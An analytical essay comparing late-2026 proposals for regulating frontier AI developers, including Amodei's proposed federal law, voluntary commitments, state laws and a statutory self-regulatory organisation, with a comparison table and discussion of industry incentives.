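On 30 November the heads of several laboratories asked for binding limits within hours of one another. The most detailed request, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a rule tying the pace of development to progress on safety. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes how they would work. Companies would have to assess risks before training an advanced model, using it internally or selling it. The government could block a model that failed independent tests. Evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop its successor.

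InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek summary of Amodei's proposal, says that either government agencies or licensed private bodies could do the testing, so the proposal overlaps with the idea of licensed auditors. Amodei wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states may exceed, and he wants companies to stay liable for harm caused by their carelessness even when they have complied with the new rules.

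A law might get more out of companies than a promise. Anthropic plans to try a voluntary waiting period of 14 days, while Amodei proposes one at least four times as long for all companies. This is what one would expect if delay hurts a company much less when its rivals delay too. Amodei also argues that, under the accord, a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk. He writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

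*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Altman and Brockman, instead want shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, with laboratories proving their safeguards before they cross the next threshold.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argues that compliance is a fixed cost, which large companies can absorb and startups cannot. He is right up to a point. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion and 20 percent for one that takes in $100 million. But legislators can exempt small companies, as New York did by applying its duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, for which the same cost would be less than 4 percent. Sacks also worries about the many small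 custom models that businesses build. An exemption would cover most of those too, though safety advocates reply that a small model may be dangerous if anyone can download and modify it.

Mowshowitz cannot see how to write a requirement for risk reports that a determined company could not game. He has similar doubts about compulsory tests, since the leading laboratories already test their models and what matters is the consequence of failing. The power to block a model would create such a consequence, if officials were willing to use it against an American company in a race with China.

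Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further and ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Ramzanali and Lenhart would prefer a new expert agency that also dealt with competition and the misuse of personal data, because AI companies build on markets that Congress never regulated. They concede that rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary today. An agency with that many jobs would take years to set up, so it would work better alongside a narrower law than in place of one.

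### Voluntary rules alone

The Trump administration and the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, prefer voluntary rules. Zuckerberg's position is similar. He wants each company to be responsible for the safety of its own products, with no public or private body overseeing them all.

This view deserves more respect than it usually gets from safety advocates. Nobody knows yet which tests predict dangerous behaviour, and a statute could lock in a bad one, as some of the old technology rules did. Voluntary arrangements leave companies free to try different methods and drop those that fail. They also avoid giving the government control over which models the public may use, a reasonable concern after the export-control episode of June. Companies can still face lawsuits and FTC action under voluntary arrangements.

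The case for self-regulation is strongest for harm to customers, who can sue or leave, but a catastrophe would mostly harm other people. The administration's conduct also weakens the case, since it did not trust voluntary rules in June, when it wanted Anthropic's models withdrawn.

### How the arrangements compare

| Task | White House accord | Standards authority | State laws | Statutory SRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
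| Status on 5 December 2026 | Signed; first deadlines on 31 December | Planned, with no launch announced | California's in force; New York's and Illinois's start in 2027 | A proposal |
| Incentive to take part | Shared reputation and good relations with the White House | Shared reputation and influence over standards | Legal duty, with small fines | A developer could not operate outside it |
| Threat behind it | A later law, which the president resists | The same | Already law, though Congress could override it | The supervising agency |
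| Who writes the rules | Each company, with common standards to follow | The authority; voting rules unknown | Each company, on subjects the law lists | The SRO, with agency approval |
| Who must follow them | Six signatories, who can leave | Unknown; probably not Meta at first | Large developers | Every developer above a set threshold |
| Who checks | An internal team, an auditor the company hires and a board committee | Auditors it certifies; its own testing undecided | State officials, and outside auditors in Illinois from 2028 | The SRO's inspectors, whom the agency oversees |
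| Penalties | None | Unknown | Up to $1 million per violation in California | Fines and suspension, with agency review |

The statutory SRO looks best in the table partly because its column describes a hypothetical good law, while the others describe what governments and companies have managed to agree on. Congress could easily pass a version with a weak overseer and a board full of industry members.

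The threat of law works differently in this industry than in the bargaining models, where companies make promises to avoid a statute they would all dislike. Anthropic says it wants the statute, while Nvidia's Huang told an audience in September that the warnings behind calls for legislation were irresponsible. A rising chance of legislation should therefore draw more effort from Meta and Nvidia than from Anthropic, whose chief executive would count the law as a success. The companies most worried about the risk also cannot use their own fear of regulation to persuade the others to cooperate.

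That chance may rise in January, when Democrats take control of Congress. Senator Elizabeth Warren has argued that Nvidia's conduct over chips and China shows why technology billionaires can't police themselves, and AP thinks some Republicans may help. But Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. The change of control therefore makes hearings and subpoenas much more likely, but a broad AI law only somewhat more likely. Congress could also weaken the existing threat by overriding state laws. An attempt to do so without federal rules to replace them failed in 2025.

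The accord and the state laws are more useful together than apart. The accord has an auditor by the end of the month, which California does not require, but it lacks a penalty like California's. If a company copies its new internal standards into the framework it publishes under SB 53, and its auditor later finds that it has ignored them, the attorney general could act, and an employee who reported the finding would have legal protection. The company could still loosen the framework, but it would have to do so publicly and give a reason. If it keeps the January standards in an internal document instead, it can change them at any time without anyone but its board and auditor knowing.
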